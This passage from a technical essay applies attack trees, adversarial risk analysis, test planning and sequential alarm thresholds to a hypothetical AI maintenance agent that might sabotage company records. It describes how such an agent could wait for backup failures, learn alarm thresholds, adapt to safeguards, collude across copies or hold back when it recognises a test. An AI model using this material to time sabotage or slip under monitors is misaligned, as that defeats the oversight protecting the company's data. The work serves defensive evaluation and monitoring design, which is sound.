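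Parnell and his co-authors still thought probabilistic analysis could help assess adversaries' capabilities, targets' weaknesses and the consequences of attacks. For an attack tree, this means measuring each step's success rate but modelling the agent's choice of steps separately.

In the lost-records tree, suppose the company can block only one leaf and the agent then chooses the best remaining pair. Blocking the clean-up job reduces the probability of the best attack from 0.06 to 0.03, and blocking shortened retention reduces it to 0.02. Blocking either of the other leaves does not reduce it, because the best attack uses neither. The company should therefore lock the retention setting.

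This assumes that the agent wants only to succeed. In adversarial risk analysis, the analyst instead assigns probabilities to the attacker's aims and knowledge, forecasts what each kind of attacker would do, and chooses the best defence against that forecast. Suppose a saboteur has a 70 percent chance of choosing the attack most likely to succeed and a 30 percent chance of choosing the least noticeable one, the migration with the backup failures. The risk is 0.7 × 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.045. Locking the retention setting makes the first kind of saboteur switch to the pair, which has a 0.02 probability of success, and the risk falls to 0.017.

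According to *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (2025), analysts have applied the method to piracy, roadside bombs and cybersecurity. It can require a lot of computing, because analysts have to simulate the attacker's problem before they can solve the defender's. For AI agents, the lack of evidence about motives is a bigger obstacle than the computing.

### Choosing a defence without a forecast

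Brown and Cox recommend robust decisions when a defender cannot settle on one set of attack probabilities. The defender lists the probabilities that fit what it knows, finds the worst expected loss for each defence, and chooses the defence whose worst loss is smallest. Their two attacks give these expected deaths:

| What the attacker can learn in advance | Defend only A | Defend only B | Split the defence |
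|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each will work (choosing A if both will) | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Splitting the defence is the robust choice because expected deaths never exceed 144,000. However, if the attacker can learn nothing, expected deaths are 60,000 higher than necessary.

The attacker in the bottom row is the least likely to attempt an attack, because there is a 28 percent chance that neither attack would work and the attacker would not try. Brown and Cox therefore regard this attacker as the lowest risk, but its probability of a successful attack is 0.72, the same as in the row above and higher than the 0.6 for the attacker who learns nothing. An attacker who can check first makes fewer failed attempts, so the defender gets fewer warnings.

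They also recommend investing in resilience, the ability to keep working through an attack or recover from it, because resilience depends less on predicting what the attacker will do. In the lost-records example, a recent backup that the agent cannot reach would help against every attack in the tree and against deletions the analyst had not thought of.

### What does the agent know, and can it wait?

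The danger from a saboteur depends partly on what it knows about the safeguards. An agent that knew nothing and picked one of the four minimal attacks at random would succeed with an average probability of 0.03. An agent that knew the success rates would choose the best single attack, which succeeds with probability 0.06. If the agent could find out in advance which steps would work, it would succeed whenever at least one workable pair of steps existed, which has a probability of 0.104. An agent that tries everything has the same probability of success, but the informed agent would make no failed attempts. When the company does not know how much the agent can find out, 0.104 is therefore the safer figure to use.

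A maintenance agent may learn a lot from its work, since it can read settings, logs and perhaps even the company's risk analysis. Keeping the attack tree out of its reach takes little effort. But secrecy is a weak defence, because the agent can also learn from which requests people approve. On the other hand, Brown and Cox point out that credible information about countermeasures can deter an attacker. Whether it would deter an AI agent depends on whether the agent cares about failing or being stopped, which the company may not know.

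An attacker's success rate also depends on its patience. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who acts only when the chance of success reaches a chosen level. A higher level means a longer wait, but a larger share of attacks succeed, so an analyst cannot estimate the success rate without knowing how patient the attacker is. Suppose the company's backups are failing unnoticed on 10 percent of days. An agent that ran the clean-up job on a random day would destroy the records with probability 0.02. If it could see the state of the backups and waited for a failure, the probability would be 0.2, making this the best attack in the tree. Months without an incident would be little evidence that an agent was not waiting for such a chance.

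Besides switching paths, attackers can also hide from a defense, attack it directly, or tolerate its effects (Jackson, Frelinger and colleagues, 2018, *Adaptation by Intelligent Adversaries to Defensive Measures*). An attack tree that treats safeguards as fixed leaves out direct attacks on them, so an analyst should ask whether the agent has permission to change each safeguard. The analyst should also ask whether the agent knows the alarm threshold, since an agent that does may adjust its behavior to it.

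### Strategy, error or habit

An AI agent could also cause the loss without planning to do harm, through an occasional error or a habit learned in training, such as shortening retention whenever storage runs low. Which calculation is suitable depends on the cause.

Past frequencies are useful for predicting accidental errors. An agent does not time its accidents for days when the backups are broken, and blocking one kind of mistake does not usually make another more common. If the company's logs show one over-broad deletion in every thousand clean-up jobs, that rate is a reasonable forecast as long as the agent and its work stay much the same.

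They can also suit habits, if the tests reproduce the conditions that trigger the habit. A test environment with plenty of storage would never reveal a habit of shortening retention periods when storage fills up. Because copies of a model share its habits, a company that runs fifty copies could find fifty shortened retention periods on the day its storage fills up.

For a strategic agent, the worst-case path is a better guide than past frequencies, which may only show what the agent chose to do under earlier safeguards. But the worst case can be too pessimistic, because it assumes that the agent knows the best path and would take it. A company that prepared only for that path could spend its whole budget defending against an attack that no agent would choose.

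Changing a safeguard and watching how the agent responds can help tell these cases apart. If the agent tries to delete records by other means more often after the company locks the retention setting, it may be adapting. This evidence is not conclusive, because an agent that habitually saves storage might also look for another way to free up space without meaning any harm, and a strategic agent might recognise the test and do nothing.

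### What if the type of agent is unknown?

Governments have a similar problem when they must protect the same places from both terrorists and natural disasters. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) models how a defender should divide resources between the two when the attacker can choose how much effort to make. A company can likewise compare safeguards against both accidental errors and strategic sabotage before it knows which kind of threat its agent poses.

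Suppose the company can afford only one of two safeguards. It can lock the retention setting, or it can install reliable alerts so that staff repair failed backups at once. In any given year there is a 10 percent chance of an accidental mass deletion, and the backups are still failing unnoticed on 10 percent of days unless the company installs the alerts. Nobody shortens retention by mistake. The probability of losing the records in a year is then:

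| Source of the loss | With the lock | With the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 0.01 | 0 |
| A strategic agent that cannot see the state of the backups | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| A strategic agent that can see it and wait | 0.20 | 0.06 |

Errors can happen whatever the agent's intentions, while the other two rows apply only if the agent attempts sabotage. Let s be the probability of such an attempt during the year. If the agent cannot see the state of the backups, the total risk is about 0.01 + 0.02s with the lock and 0.06s with the alerts. The two are equal when s is 25 percent, so the company only needs a reason to believe that s is above or below that level.

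A robust decision depends on the range of values the company considers. If it allows s to be anything up to 100 percent, the worst case is 0.03 with the lock and 0.06 with the alerts, so it should choose the lock. If it is confident that s is no more than 5 percent, the worst case is 0.011 with the lock and 0.003 with the alerts, so the alerts are better. Here, considering every possible value would protect the company from an agent that is almost certain to attack, but leave it exposed to ordinary errors.

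The comparison changes again if the agent can see when the backups have failed and wait until then to attack. The risk with the lock is then 0.01 + 0.2s, which is higher than the alerts' 0.06s for every value of s. The alerts are the better choice however likely sabotage is, so the company would learn more from checking what the agent can see than from refining its estimate of s.

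## How would a tree become a test plan?

A tester can turn each leaf of an attack tree into a test of one step, and each minimal attack into a test of a whole chain. The lost-records tree has four chains, each pairing either the clean-up job or the migration with either shortened retention or unnoticed backup failures.

For each leaf, the plan lists what the agent must be able to do, what access it needs and which safeguard should stop it:

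| Leaf | Capability | Access | Safeguard to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-broad clean-up job | Work out which records a filter will delete | Run jobs on the live database | Review of large deletions |
| Faulty migration | Move records between two systems | Write to both systems | Comparison of old and new records before anyone removes the old ones |
| Shortened retention | Work out when the last good copy will expire | Change backup settings | Approval by a second person |
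| Unnoticed backup failures | Recognise that the backups are not working | Read the backup logs | Alerts to staff and regular test restorations |

The tester also has to decide in advance what counts as success. A shorter retention period does no damage if someone reverses it the next day, so this step should count as a success only if the setting is still in force when the last good copy expires. The leaf for backup failures needs two tests, because the agent might cause a failure or might find one and not report it. In the first test the backups work at the start, and in the second they are already failing.

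### Testing single steps

To test a single step, the tester sets up the system as the earlier steps would have left it, gives the agent the necessary access and tells it what to achieve. In *Verifying agentic AI controls with attack tree micro simulations*, security consultant Christian Schneider (2026) recommends starting with safeguards that many attack paths must get past and those with no further safeguard behind them. Schneider also suggests labelling each node with the strength of its evidence, from "assumed" to confirmed in a test of the whole path. The article illustrates the method with an invented example and has no data on how well it works.

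Single-step tests take less work partly because every run reaches the step being tested. If a tester ran the attack that combines the clean-up job with shortened retention 300 times, stopping each run if the clean-up job failed, only about 60 runs would reach the retention change and about 18 would succeed, with the tree's probabilities. Testing the retention change separately would give 300 attempts at it from 300 short runs. The results also apply to every attack that includes the step. The earlier tree with twenty conditions has more than a million minimal attacks but only forty leaves to test.

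An AND gate can save more work. If neither way of losing the backups can succeed, all four attacks fail, whatever happens to the live records.

Phuong and colleagues used this method in 2024 to test AI models on tasks related to spreading copies of themselves. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes one task with four milestones. Two Gemini models each made ten unguided attempts at every milestone from a prepared starting point, and every attempt failed. From the forty failures per model, Phuong and colleagues calculated an upper bound of less than one in 2,700 on the chance of completing the whole task. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would have given a bound of about one in 12 by the same kind of calculation.

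The lower figure depends on assuming that the milestones are independent and the prepared starting points are realistic. An agent that reaches a milestone by itself may have learned useful things about the system on the way, or the system may be in a different state from the prepared one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* cites a finding by Højmark and colleagues (2024) that milestone-based estimates can be lower than the success rate on the whole task. A company that tested only single steps could therefore be too confident that its agent could not do harm.

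### Testing whole chains

In an end-to-end test, the tester gives the agent the harmful outcome as its goal, and the agent has to find and carry out the steps itself. The tester needs a simulated company with invented records, working backups, and people or programs that play the approvers. The simulation's clock must run faster than a real one, because the last good backup may not expire until a week after the deletion. At the end, the tester tries to restore the records and counts the run as a success for the agent only if they can't be restored.

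These tests show whether the agent can plan, because it has to realise for itself that deleting the live records is not enough. In a single-step test, the tester has already chosen the step. These tests also show whether the agent can recover from errors, for instance by switching to the clean-up job after a failed migration.

Safeguards can also affect one another. Staff might respond to an alert about a large deletion and to an alert about failed backups when each is tested separately. But if both alerts reach the same busy administrator on the same morning, one may go unread. The interaction could also help, because the deletion alert might prompt the administrator to check the backups and discover that they have been failing for weeks.

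The company can easily stage all four minimal attacks. If it could stage only two, the clean-up job with shortened retention and the migration with the backup failures would be good choices. The first is the most likely to succeed, the second attracts the least attention, and together they include every leaf. In some runs, the tester should let the agent choose its own route, since it may find one that is missing from the tree.

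Someone also has to read the logs of failed runs, since a run that ends because of a broken tool is no evidence that a safeguard works. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that in many evaluations, errors in using tools account for half or more of the failed tasks. It also describes a cybersecurity evaluation in which AISI researchers underestimated models because some had refused the task or stopped working on it.

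### Which test should come next?

A useful measure for choosing tests is the Birnbaum importance of a leaf, which comes from reliability engineering. It is the probability of the harmful outcome if the step is certain to succeed, minus the probability if the step is certain to fail:

I(x) = P(loss if x succeeds) − P(loss if x fails)

If the clean-up job always works, the company loses its records whenever it has no usable backup, which has a probability of 0.37. If the job never works, only the migration can delete the live records, and the probability of losing the records falls to 0.1 × 0.37 = 0.037. The importance of the clean-up job is the difference, 0.333. This is also the probability that, given how the other steps turn out, the clean-up job decides whether the records are lost.

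An error in the estimate for a leaf changes the result at the top by the size of the error times the leaf's importance. If the clean-up job succeeds 30 percent of the time instead of 20, the probability of losing the records rises by about 0.033. Multiplying the importance by the width of the range that the company considers plausible shows how much a perfect measurement of the leaf could matter. With the ranges from the earlier interval calculation, the results are:

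| Leaf | Importance | Plausible range | Importance × width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-broad clean-up job | 0.333 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.067 |
| Faulty migration | 0.296 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.030 |
| Shortened retention | 0.252 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.050 |
| Unnoticed backup failures | 0.196 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.020 |

The company should test the clean-up job first and the retention change second. The migration has a higher importance than the retention change but ranks below it because the company is less uncertain about the migration. If testing the clean-up job cost twice as much as testing the retention change, the retention change would come first, because its score of 0.050 is more than half the clean-up job's 0.067.

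The best step to test may not be the best one to block. Blocking the clean-up job would reduce the total probability from 0.104 to 0.037, while blocking the retention change would reduce it to 0.028.

These figures assume that the agent tries everything. If it follows only its best plan, only the clean-up job and the retention change are worth measuring more precisely. Even if either of the other two steps were at the top of its range, no plan containing it would have a probability above 0.06, as long as the remaining estimates are correct.

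A company without any probabilities could count how many minimal attacks include each step. In the lost-records tree, this count can't rank the steps, because each one belongs to two of the four minimal attacks. The count can also rank the most important step last. Closing the shared cloud account is a minimal attack by itself, so it belongs to only one attack, but its importance is 1 − 0.104 = 0.896, far higher than that of any other step. The count works better when all the minimal attacks have about the same number of steps.

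The ranking also depends on ranges that may be wrong. Backup failures come last in the table partly because the company thinks it knows how common they are. But GitLab's staff did not know their backups were failing until they needed one. A sensible plan therefore still includes some tests for steps that everyone believes they understand.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of a tree's minimal attacks that testers have staged. The two chains recommended above include every leaf but cover only half of the minimal attacks. Listing the other half is useful because the company can then see which specific combinations it has not tried.

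The testers can't try every chain in the tree with twenty conditions, but they can choose a smaller target. Two chains can include all forty leaves. Eight well-chosen chains can include every pair of leaves that meet different conditions, so the testers may see how any two steps interact. They could still miss problems that require a particular combination of three steps.

An agent could succeed in every test even when coverage is full, because coverage counts tests and not their results. Coverage is also the same whether an attack was run once or 300 times, and it doesn't show whether the agent shortened retention before or after it deleted the records.

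Coverage also depends on who drew the tree. If the analyst adds GitLab's deletion command to the lost-records tree, the number of minimal attacks rises from four to six. The coverage of a company that had staged the original four would fall from 100 to 67 percent, although its tests had not changed. Sonderen (2019), in *A Manual for Attack Trees*, found that analysts rely heavily on personal experience when they draw trees, so their trees vary considerably. Two companies' coverage is therefore comparable only if they use the same tree.

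### Do attack trees help analysts find threats?

In 2009, Opdahl and Sindre compared attack trees with misuse cases, which describe how someone could abuse each function of a system. *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, summarises the experiment, in which 63 students looked for security threats. The results suggested that people might find more threats with attack trees, but Opdahl and Sindre did not assess whether the threats were correct or relevant. The students did not prefer either method.

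According to a doctoral thesis by Labunets, the students had ten minutes of training in each method and thirty minutes to find threats. Such a short task favours whichever method produces ideas fastest, so it is weak evidence about an analyst who has weeks to build a tree and discard bad ideas.

Karpati, Redda and colleagues (2014) repeated the comparison with practitioners in *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting*. The practitioners, who spent about two hours on the task, also found more threats with attack trees, so the earlier result was probably not limited to students. They found more threats from the earlier stages of a system's development with misuse cases, which is a reason to use both methods.

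The evidence on whether diagrams are better than text is mixed. Labunets ran two experiments in which master's students used a graphical method and a textual one to analyse an electricity network. In the first, 28 students worked in groups, and the graphical method was better for finding threats. In the second, 29 students worked alone, and the textual method was better once the analysis took the quality of the results into account. Working in groups could explain the difference, but the experiments were small enough that chance is also a plausible explanation. Labunets concluded that neither kind of method was clearly more effective, although people preferred the graphical ones. The graphical method did not use attack trees, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about them.

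A catalogue of trees does not ensure a thorough search either. Scandariato and colleagues studied 57 master's students who used STRIDE, a Microsoft method that comes with 12 trees of common threats. The students analysed a digital publishing system in small teams and overlooked many threats. Because the study had no comparison group, we don't know whether they would have missed even more without the trees.

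More recent studies have mainly tested whether people understand attack-defense trees, which add countermeasures to an attack tree. In *Evaluating the understandability and user acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees* (Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues, 2025), 25 people tested online and 49 tested in person understood the trees well and found them easy to use. In *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (Schiele and Gadyatskaya, 2025), 102 students worked on tasks that included drawing a tree of their own. The 49 with little background in computer science did about as well as the other 53. Whether a technical background helps is still unsettled, because an earlier study by Lallie and colleagues found a clear advantage for people with technical training.

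These results are encouraging for a company that wants managers and database administrators to discuss the same tree, but they do not show that a tree helps anyone discover an attack. In a bachelor's thesis, Gerritse (2026) asked 36 people to list the paths in a tree and in an attack graph. People can list every path in a diagram without noticing that the diagram is missing one.

Neither these studies nor the earlier ones that Schiele and Gadyatskaya review concerned sabotage by AI agents. It therefore appears that no one has tested whether attack trees help people find ways an AI agent could do harm.

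### An experiment to check the tree

Sommestad and Sandström (2015) did a similar check on attack graphs in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*. They used MulVAL to predict which of 199 machines in eight fictitious organisations an attacker could compromise. Two teams then attacked the networks for two days. The teams compromised 29 percent of the machines that MulVAL had classed as impossible to compromise, more than three times the rate for those it had classed as possible.

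The more serious errors were the "impossible" ratings for machines that the teams did compromise. Those ratings were clearly wrong, whereas a machine that survived could still have been vulnerable, because the teams may not have had time to try every machine. Sommestad and Sandström blamed mainly the scanner that supplied the data on security weaknesses and the way MulVAL interpreted those data.

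A company could test the lost-records tree in four steps:

1. The analysts write down the tree and their predicted probabilities for each leaf, each minimal attack and the total, and do not change them afterwards.
2. People who have not seen the tree build the simulated company and write the scenarios.
3. The agent attempts to destroy the records, following an assigned minimal attack in some runs and choosing its own route in others.
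4. The analysts compare the predictions with the results, including the routes that the agent chose.

For the clean-up job with shortened retention, the tree predicts about 12 successes in 200 runs. If both steps depend on the careless approver, there should be about 24, and 200 runs would usually be enough to tell the difference. Detecting smaller errors takes far more runs. Leaving out GitLab's deletion command lowers the predicted total from 0.130 to 0.104, and the company would need about 900 runs for an 80 percent chance of detecting this from the success rate alone. Reading the logs is much quicker, because a single run in which the agent uses the command reveals the missing leaf.

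Evaluators can also use the logs to find out why a prediction was wrong. If each step succeeds as often in the chain as it did alone, but the two succeed together more often than predicted, their successes probably share a cause. If a step's success rate in the chain differs from its rate alone, its prepared starting point was probably unrealistic. Errors can also cancel out. If a broken tool caused half the runs to fail, a true success rate of 12 percent would look like the predicted 6 percent.

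The company should also ask a few experts who have not seen the tree to estimate the probability of the whole attack. If their estimates are as close to the results as the tree's, the tree has not improved the forecast, though it may still be useful for finding attack paths.

The company could test that second use by randomly assigning teams to three groups, all with the same documents and the same amount of time. One group would get the tree, another its four minimal attacks as a plain list, and the third neither. Comparing the first two groups would separate the benefit of the tree's structure from the benefit of starting with four known attacks. Judges who do not know each team's group would remove duplicate paths, and testers would stage the rest to see which work. Staging the paths would avoid the main weakness of the 2009 experiment, which counted threats without checking them.

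The main obstacle is the number of teams needed. Suppose teams without a tree find ten working paths on average, with a standard deviation of three. Detecting an improvement of two paths with 80 percent probability would take about 36 teams with a tree and 36 without. Labunets's first experiment with the graphical method had 15 groups of students in total. Several companies would probably have to share the work.

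The analysts should separately count the paths that were not in the original tree. Teams with the tree might find more paths overall but fewer new ones, because the branches they see limit what they think of, as in the experiments with the car that would not start. If so, the company should have people search for paths before showing them the tree.

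## How could a tree set the point at which a monitor raises an alarm?

A monitor sees each action once and has to decide immediately whether to raise an alarm, whereas a tester can run an attack hundreds of times before drawing a conclusion. An attack tree helps the monitor because it shows what the agent's earlier actions have made possible. But the right alarm threshold also depends on how rare sabotage is, how much disruption an alarm causes and whether anyone can still respond in time.

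### Tracking an insider's progress

*Using Attack Trees to Identify Malicious Attacks from Authorized Insiders* (Ray and Poolsapassit, 2005) presents a method for catching insiders who do harm through operations they are allowed to perform. It builds on an earlier system in which users declared their planned activities before logging in, and a monitor checked whether they departed from the plan. Ray and Poolsapassit pointed out that a user could launch an attack while following the plan.

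Their method starts by cutting the attack tree down to the steps that a user's permitted operations allow. It then calculates m, the least effort needed to reach the top of the tree. Moving up from one node to the next takes one unit of effort:

- A leaf has m = 0.
- At an OR gate, m is the lowest value among the children, plus 1.
- At an AND gate, m is the sum of the children's values, plus 1 for each child.

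In the lost-records tree, each OR gate has m = 0 + 1 = 1. The AND gate at the top has two children, so m = 1 + 1 + 2 = 4.

The number n is how many of these units the user has completed on the path where they have got furthest. The monitor raises an alarm when n/m reaches a chosen threshold. If the agent shortens retention and the monitor counts this as reaching the node above it, the ratio is 1/4. The clean-up job then raises it to 2/4. The other two units count only when the loss is permanent, so the ratio stays at 2/4 until the last good copy expires, then jumps to 1. With a threshold of 1/4, every retention change would set off an alarm. With a threshold of 2/4, the company would have up to a week to restore the records. Any higher threshold would set off the alarm only after the loss was permanent.

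In this method, an alarm triggers preparations for possible sabotage and does not mean that the agent is guilty. The system keeps more detailed logs, saves its state more often and gets ready to recover. For the lost records, the obvious preparation is to make an extra copy that the agent cannot reach.

When a company trims the tree, it should keep any step that could happen by accident. Suppose an agent can run clean-up jobs and migrations but has no access to the backups. By Ray and Poolsapassit's definition, no attack remains in its tree, because the top gate needs both branches. But backups can also fail without the agent's help, as GitLab's did.

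Trimming the tree for each user separately also hides attacks that two users carry out together. Ray and Poolsapassit would add a tree for the whole system if the company suspects collusion. A company that runs many copies of one model has good reason to add one. The system-wide tree would cause more false alarms, though, because one copy may shorten a retention period and another may delete old records for unrelated, innocent reasons.

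### Progress is not probability

Ray and Poolsapassit call n/m the probability that the user's attack succeeds, but it only measures how far the attack has progressed. If it were a calibrated probability, a quarter of the agents with a ratio of 1/4 would go on to destroy the records, but most agents that shorten retention are just saving storage.

The ratio also treats easy and hard steps alike, and it depends on how the analyst draws the tree. An equivalent tree could list the four minimal attacks under one OR gate. Each attack would then have m = 2, and the whole tree m = 3. Shortening retention would not complete any node, so n/m would be 0 instead of 1/4, even though the agent had done the same thing.

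Ray and Poolsapassit did not assign error rates to their method because, they said, it gives early warnings instead of detecting intrusions. But early warnings can also be wrong, and a company that acts on them needs to know how often. They had not yet built a prototype or run simulations. They also acknowledged that the ratio never falls, so it would stay at 1/4 even after an administrator restored the ninety-day retention period.

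A company can judge how strongly progress through the tree suggests sabotage by measuring how often ordinary work gets equally far. Suppose one in 2,000 innocent maintenance projects includes both a cut in retention and a large deletion, and one project in 100,000 is sabotage that uses both. An alarm on the combination would go off about 51 times in 100,000 projects, and one of those alarms would be for sabotage. Either action alone would be much weaker evidence, because each is far more common in innocent work.

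Agrafiotis, Legg and colleagues (2014), in *Towards a User and Role-based Sequential Behavioural Analysis Tool*, instead use trees to record the sequences of actions that each employee normally performs, and raise an alarm when a new sequence is unlike all earlier ones. This method requires no list of attacks, so it could catch some that the analyst missed. But unusual work is often harmless, and an attack made of routine steps may not look unusual. Agrafiotis and colleagues demonstrated the method only on synthetic logs.

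### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms if the behaviour it looks for is rare. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagines a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. If the monitor catches both and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000, it raises about one false alarm a day, and two thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2 percent of its alarms are real.

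The share of alarms that are real depends much less on how many intrusions the monitor catches. At the lower false-alarm rate, about 58 percent of alarms are still real if the monitor catches 70 percent of intrusions instead of all of them. The base-rate fallacy in Axelsson's title is people's tendency to overlook how rare an event is when they judge such results.

The same arithmetic applies to sabotage. Suppose a chain of work has four steps. The agent looks up when the last good copy will expire, shortens retention, widens the filter of a clean-up job and runs the job. The monitor flags each step with probability 0.3 if the agent intends sabotage and 0.01 if it does not, and the flags are independent. One chain in 100,000 is sabotage. The company can choose how many flags it requires for an alarm:

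| Flags required | Sabotage caught | False alarms per 100,000 chains | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 76% | 3,940 | 1 in 5,200 |
| At least two | 35% | 59 | 1 in 170 |
| At least three | 8% | 0.4 | 1 in 6 |
| Four | 0.8% | 0.001 | 9 in 10 |

The figures in the top row come from the chance that the monitor flags no step. For sabotage that chance is 0.7⁴ = 0.24, so the monitor catches 76 percent of sabotage chains. For innocent work it is 0.99⁴ = 0.961, so 3.9 percent of innocent chains set off an alarm. Requiring a second flag removes more than 98 percent of the false alarms but misses more than half of the sabotage that a single flag would have caught.

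A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of attacks caught against the share of harmless events flagged. Changing the threshold only selects another point on the curve. To catch more sabotage with the same number of false alarms, the company needs to give the monitor better evidence, such as the state of the backups when it reviews a deletion.

Nearly all chains are innocent, so finding that nearly all chains without an alarm are innocent gives a manager little reason to trust the monitor. If the company requires only one flag to raise an alarm, the absence of an alarm lowers the probability of sabotage from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 400,000.

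The table is also optimistic because it assumes flags are independent, but flags on innocent steps can share a cause. Suppose one innocent chain in 1,000 belongs to a large storage project, where the monitor flags each step with probability 0.5. The average flag rate for innocent steps rises only from 1 to 1.05 percent, but false alarms under the two-flag rule more than double, and only about one alarm in 370 is real.

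Nobody knows the base rate of sabotage by AI agents, and the 1 in 100,000 used here is invented. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no higher than that, a company would have to thoroughly examine about 300,000 randomly chosen chains and find no sabotage.

### Combining evidence from several steps

Counting flags ignores the steps without flags, which are also evidence. The monitor can use both kinds of step by giving each a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the agent intends sabotage, divided by its probability if the agent does not. In the example, a flag has a ratio of 0.3 / 0.01 = 30, and a step without a flag has a ratio of 0.7 / 0.99, or about 0.71. If the steps are independent, the monitor multiplies their ratios.

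To get the probability of sabotage, the monitor multiplies the result by the odds before any evidence, which are 1 to 99,999:

| Evidence so far | Combined ratio | Probability of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| One flag | 30 | 1 in 3,300 |
| One flag, then three steps without one | 10.6 | 1 in 9,400 |
| Two flags | 900 | 1 in 112 |
| Four flags | 810,000 | 9 in 10 |

Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) turned this calculation into a procedure for deciding when to stop collecting evidence. The tester updates the ratio after each observation. The tester accepts the suspicion if the ratio is above an upper threshold, rejects it if the ratio is below a lower one, and otherwise waits for the next observation.

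The thresholds follow from the error rates the tester will accept. With a false-alarm probability α and a detection probability β, the upper threshold is approximately β / α and the lower one (1 − β) / (1 − α). For α = 0.01 and β = 0.99, these are 99 and about 0.01. In the example, two flags in a row would raise an alarm. Clearing the agent would take 14 unflagged steps in a row, so the monitor could never clear it within one four-step chain.

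Such tests can be fast. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) applied Wald's method to scanners, which are computers that try one address after another on a network in search of a way in. Scanners often try addresses where nothing answers, which legitimate visitors do less because they usually know which address they want. Jung and colleagues assumed that 80 percent of a legitimate visitor's attempts succeed, compared with 20 percent of a scanner's. Each failed attempt therefore multiplies the ratio by four, and four failures in a row give 256, above the threshold of 99.

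At one research laboratory, the test caught all 122 scanners that the existing system had found, after an average of four attempts each, whereas the existing system waited until a computer had tried 20 addresses. The new test wrongly flagged 33 of 2,811 apparently harmless computers, close to the 1 percent it was designed to allow. Most of the 33 were web crawlers and proxies, legitimate programs that behave somewhat like scanners. The results may overstate the test's accuracy because Jung and colleagues identified many of the scanners by their failed connections, which the test also uses. They acknowledged that this was nearly circular.

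If flags tend to occur together in innocent work, the monitor should use the probability of the whole pattern of flags instead of multiplying the probabilities of the individual flags.

A company should also keep testing an agent after a test finds it harmless. Jung, Schechter and Berger (2004), in *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections*, note that the earlier method tested each computer only once, although a harmless computer may later become infected. An AI agent may also behave differently after an update or in a new task. The company can start a new test for each chain of work, or stop the ratio from falling below 1, so that months of good behaviour do not cancel out later flags.

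Wald's thresholds do not include the base rate. If one chain in 100,000 is a sabotage attempt, even a likelihood ratio of 99 raises the probability of sabotage to only about 1 in 1,000. Whether that justifies an alarm depends on how much disruption it would cause and how much harm it could prevent.

### When is an alarm worth its cost?

Let p be the current probability that the agent is attempting sabotage, and let L be the loss if the attempt causes the full harm. The chance that sabotage at this stage leads to that harm, if nobody responds, is h. Without an alarm, the expected loss is p × h × L. A response prevents a share s of it but costs c, whether or not the suspicion is correct. With an alarm, the expected loss is therefore p × h × (1 − s) × L + c. The alarm is worthwhile if it lowers the total:

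p × h × s × L > c, or p > c / (h × s × L)

Suppose an alarm costs $100, mostly for a reviewer's time, and losing the records would cost $10 million. The threshold then changes as the attack proceeds:

| Stage | h | s | Raise an alarm if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 in 9,000 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 in 32,000 |
| Late | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 in 16,000 |

The monitor should be most sensitive in the middle of an attack. Early on, most attempts would fail without intervention, so there is less harm to prevent. In the late stage, harm is likely, but a response can prevent little of it. Making the monitor steadily more sensitive as n/m grows would not account for this limit on late responses.

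All three thresholds are far below the point at which most people would call an agent suspicious. With a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a single flag is enough to raise an alarm at any stage. There would then be about 5,200 alarms for each real case, at a total cost of $520,000. That is still less than the average saving from responding to a real case, which is $900,000 in the early stage and $3.2 million in the middle stage.

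The number of flags needed for an alarm depends heavily on the base rate of sabotage. If only one chain in 10 million were sabotage, one flag would raise the probability of sabotage to about 1 in 333,000, which is too low for an alarm at any stage. Two flags would raise it to about 1 in 11,000, which is high enough for an alarm in the middle and late stages but not in the early one.

An attack tree can supply h. With the four independent probabilities used earlier, a saboteur that has already shortened retention and will try both ways of deleting the live records has a 0.28 chance of succeeding. If it has deleted the live records but the backups are still good, it has a 0.37 chance of destroying the backups too. The tree does not give p, which has to come from the base rate and the evidence.

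Different responses need different thresholds. Pausing all maintenance might cost $10,000, which raises each threshold a hundredfold, to 1 in 90 in the early stage, 1 in 320 in the middle stage and 1 in 160 in the late stage. Two flags put the probability at 1 in 112, which would justify a pause in the middle or late stage but not in the early one. An extra backup might cost $1. If it prevented as much harm as a review, it would be worth making even at the base rate of 1 in 100,000, so the company should make one before every large deletion rather than wait for an alarm.

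When a loss is hard to price, the company can use the rule in reverse to find the loss its threshold implies. If a review costs $100 and the company ignores every suspicion below 1 in 1,000 in the middle stage, it is acting as if the loss would be no more than about $310,000. A manager who thinks that figure is far too low has a reason to lower the threshold.

### Will anyone respond in time?

Physical security specialists can estimate at least the part of s that depends on time. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) introduced the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, which gives the probability that guards can interrupt a particular sequence of actions before the intruder finishes. The calculation is simple enough for a programmable pocket calculator.

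The principle behind it is timely detection. According to the International Training Course's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), which Sandia National Laboratories published for nuclear security staff, an alarm helps only if the intruder still needs more time to finish than the guards need to arrive. The last detector that meets this condition is the critical detection point. The probability of interruption counts only detectors up to and including that point:

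P(interruption) = 1 − (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × … × (1 − dₖ)

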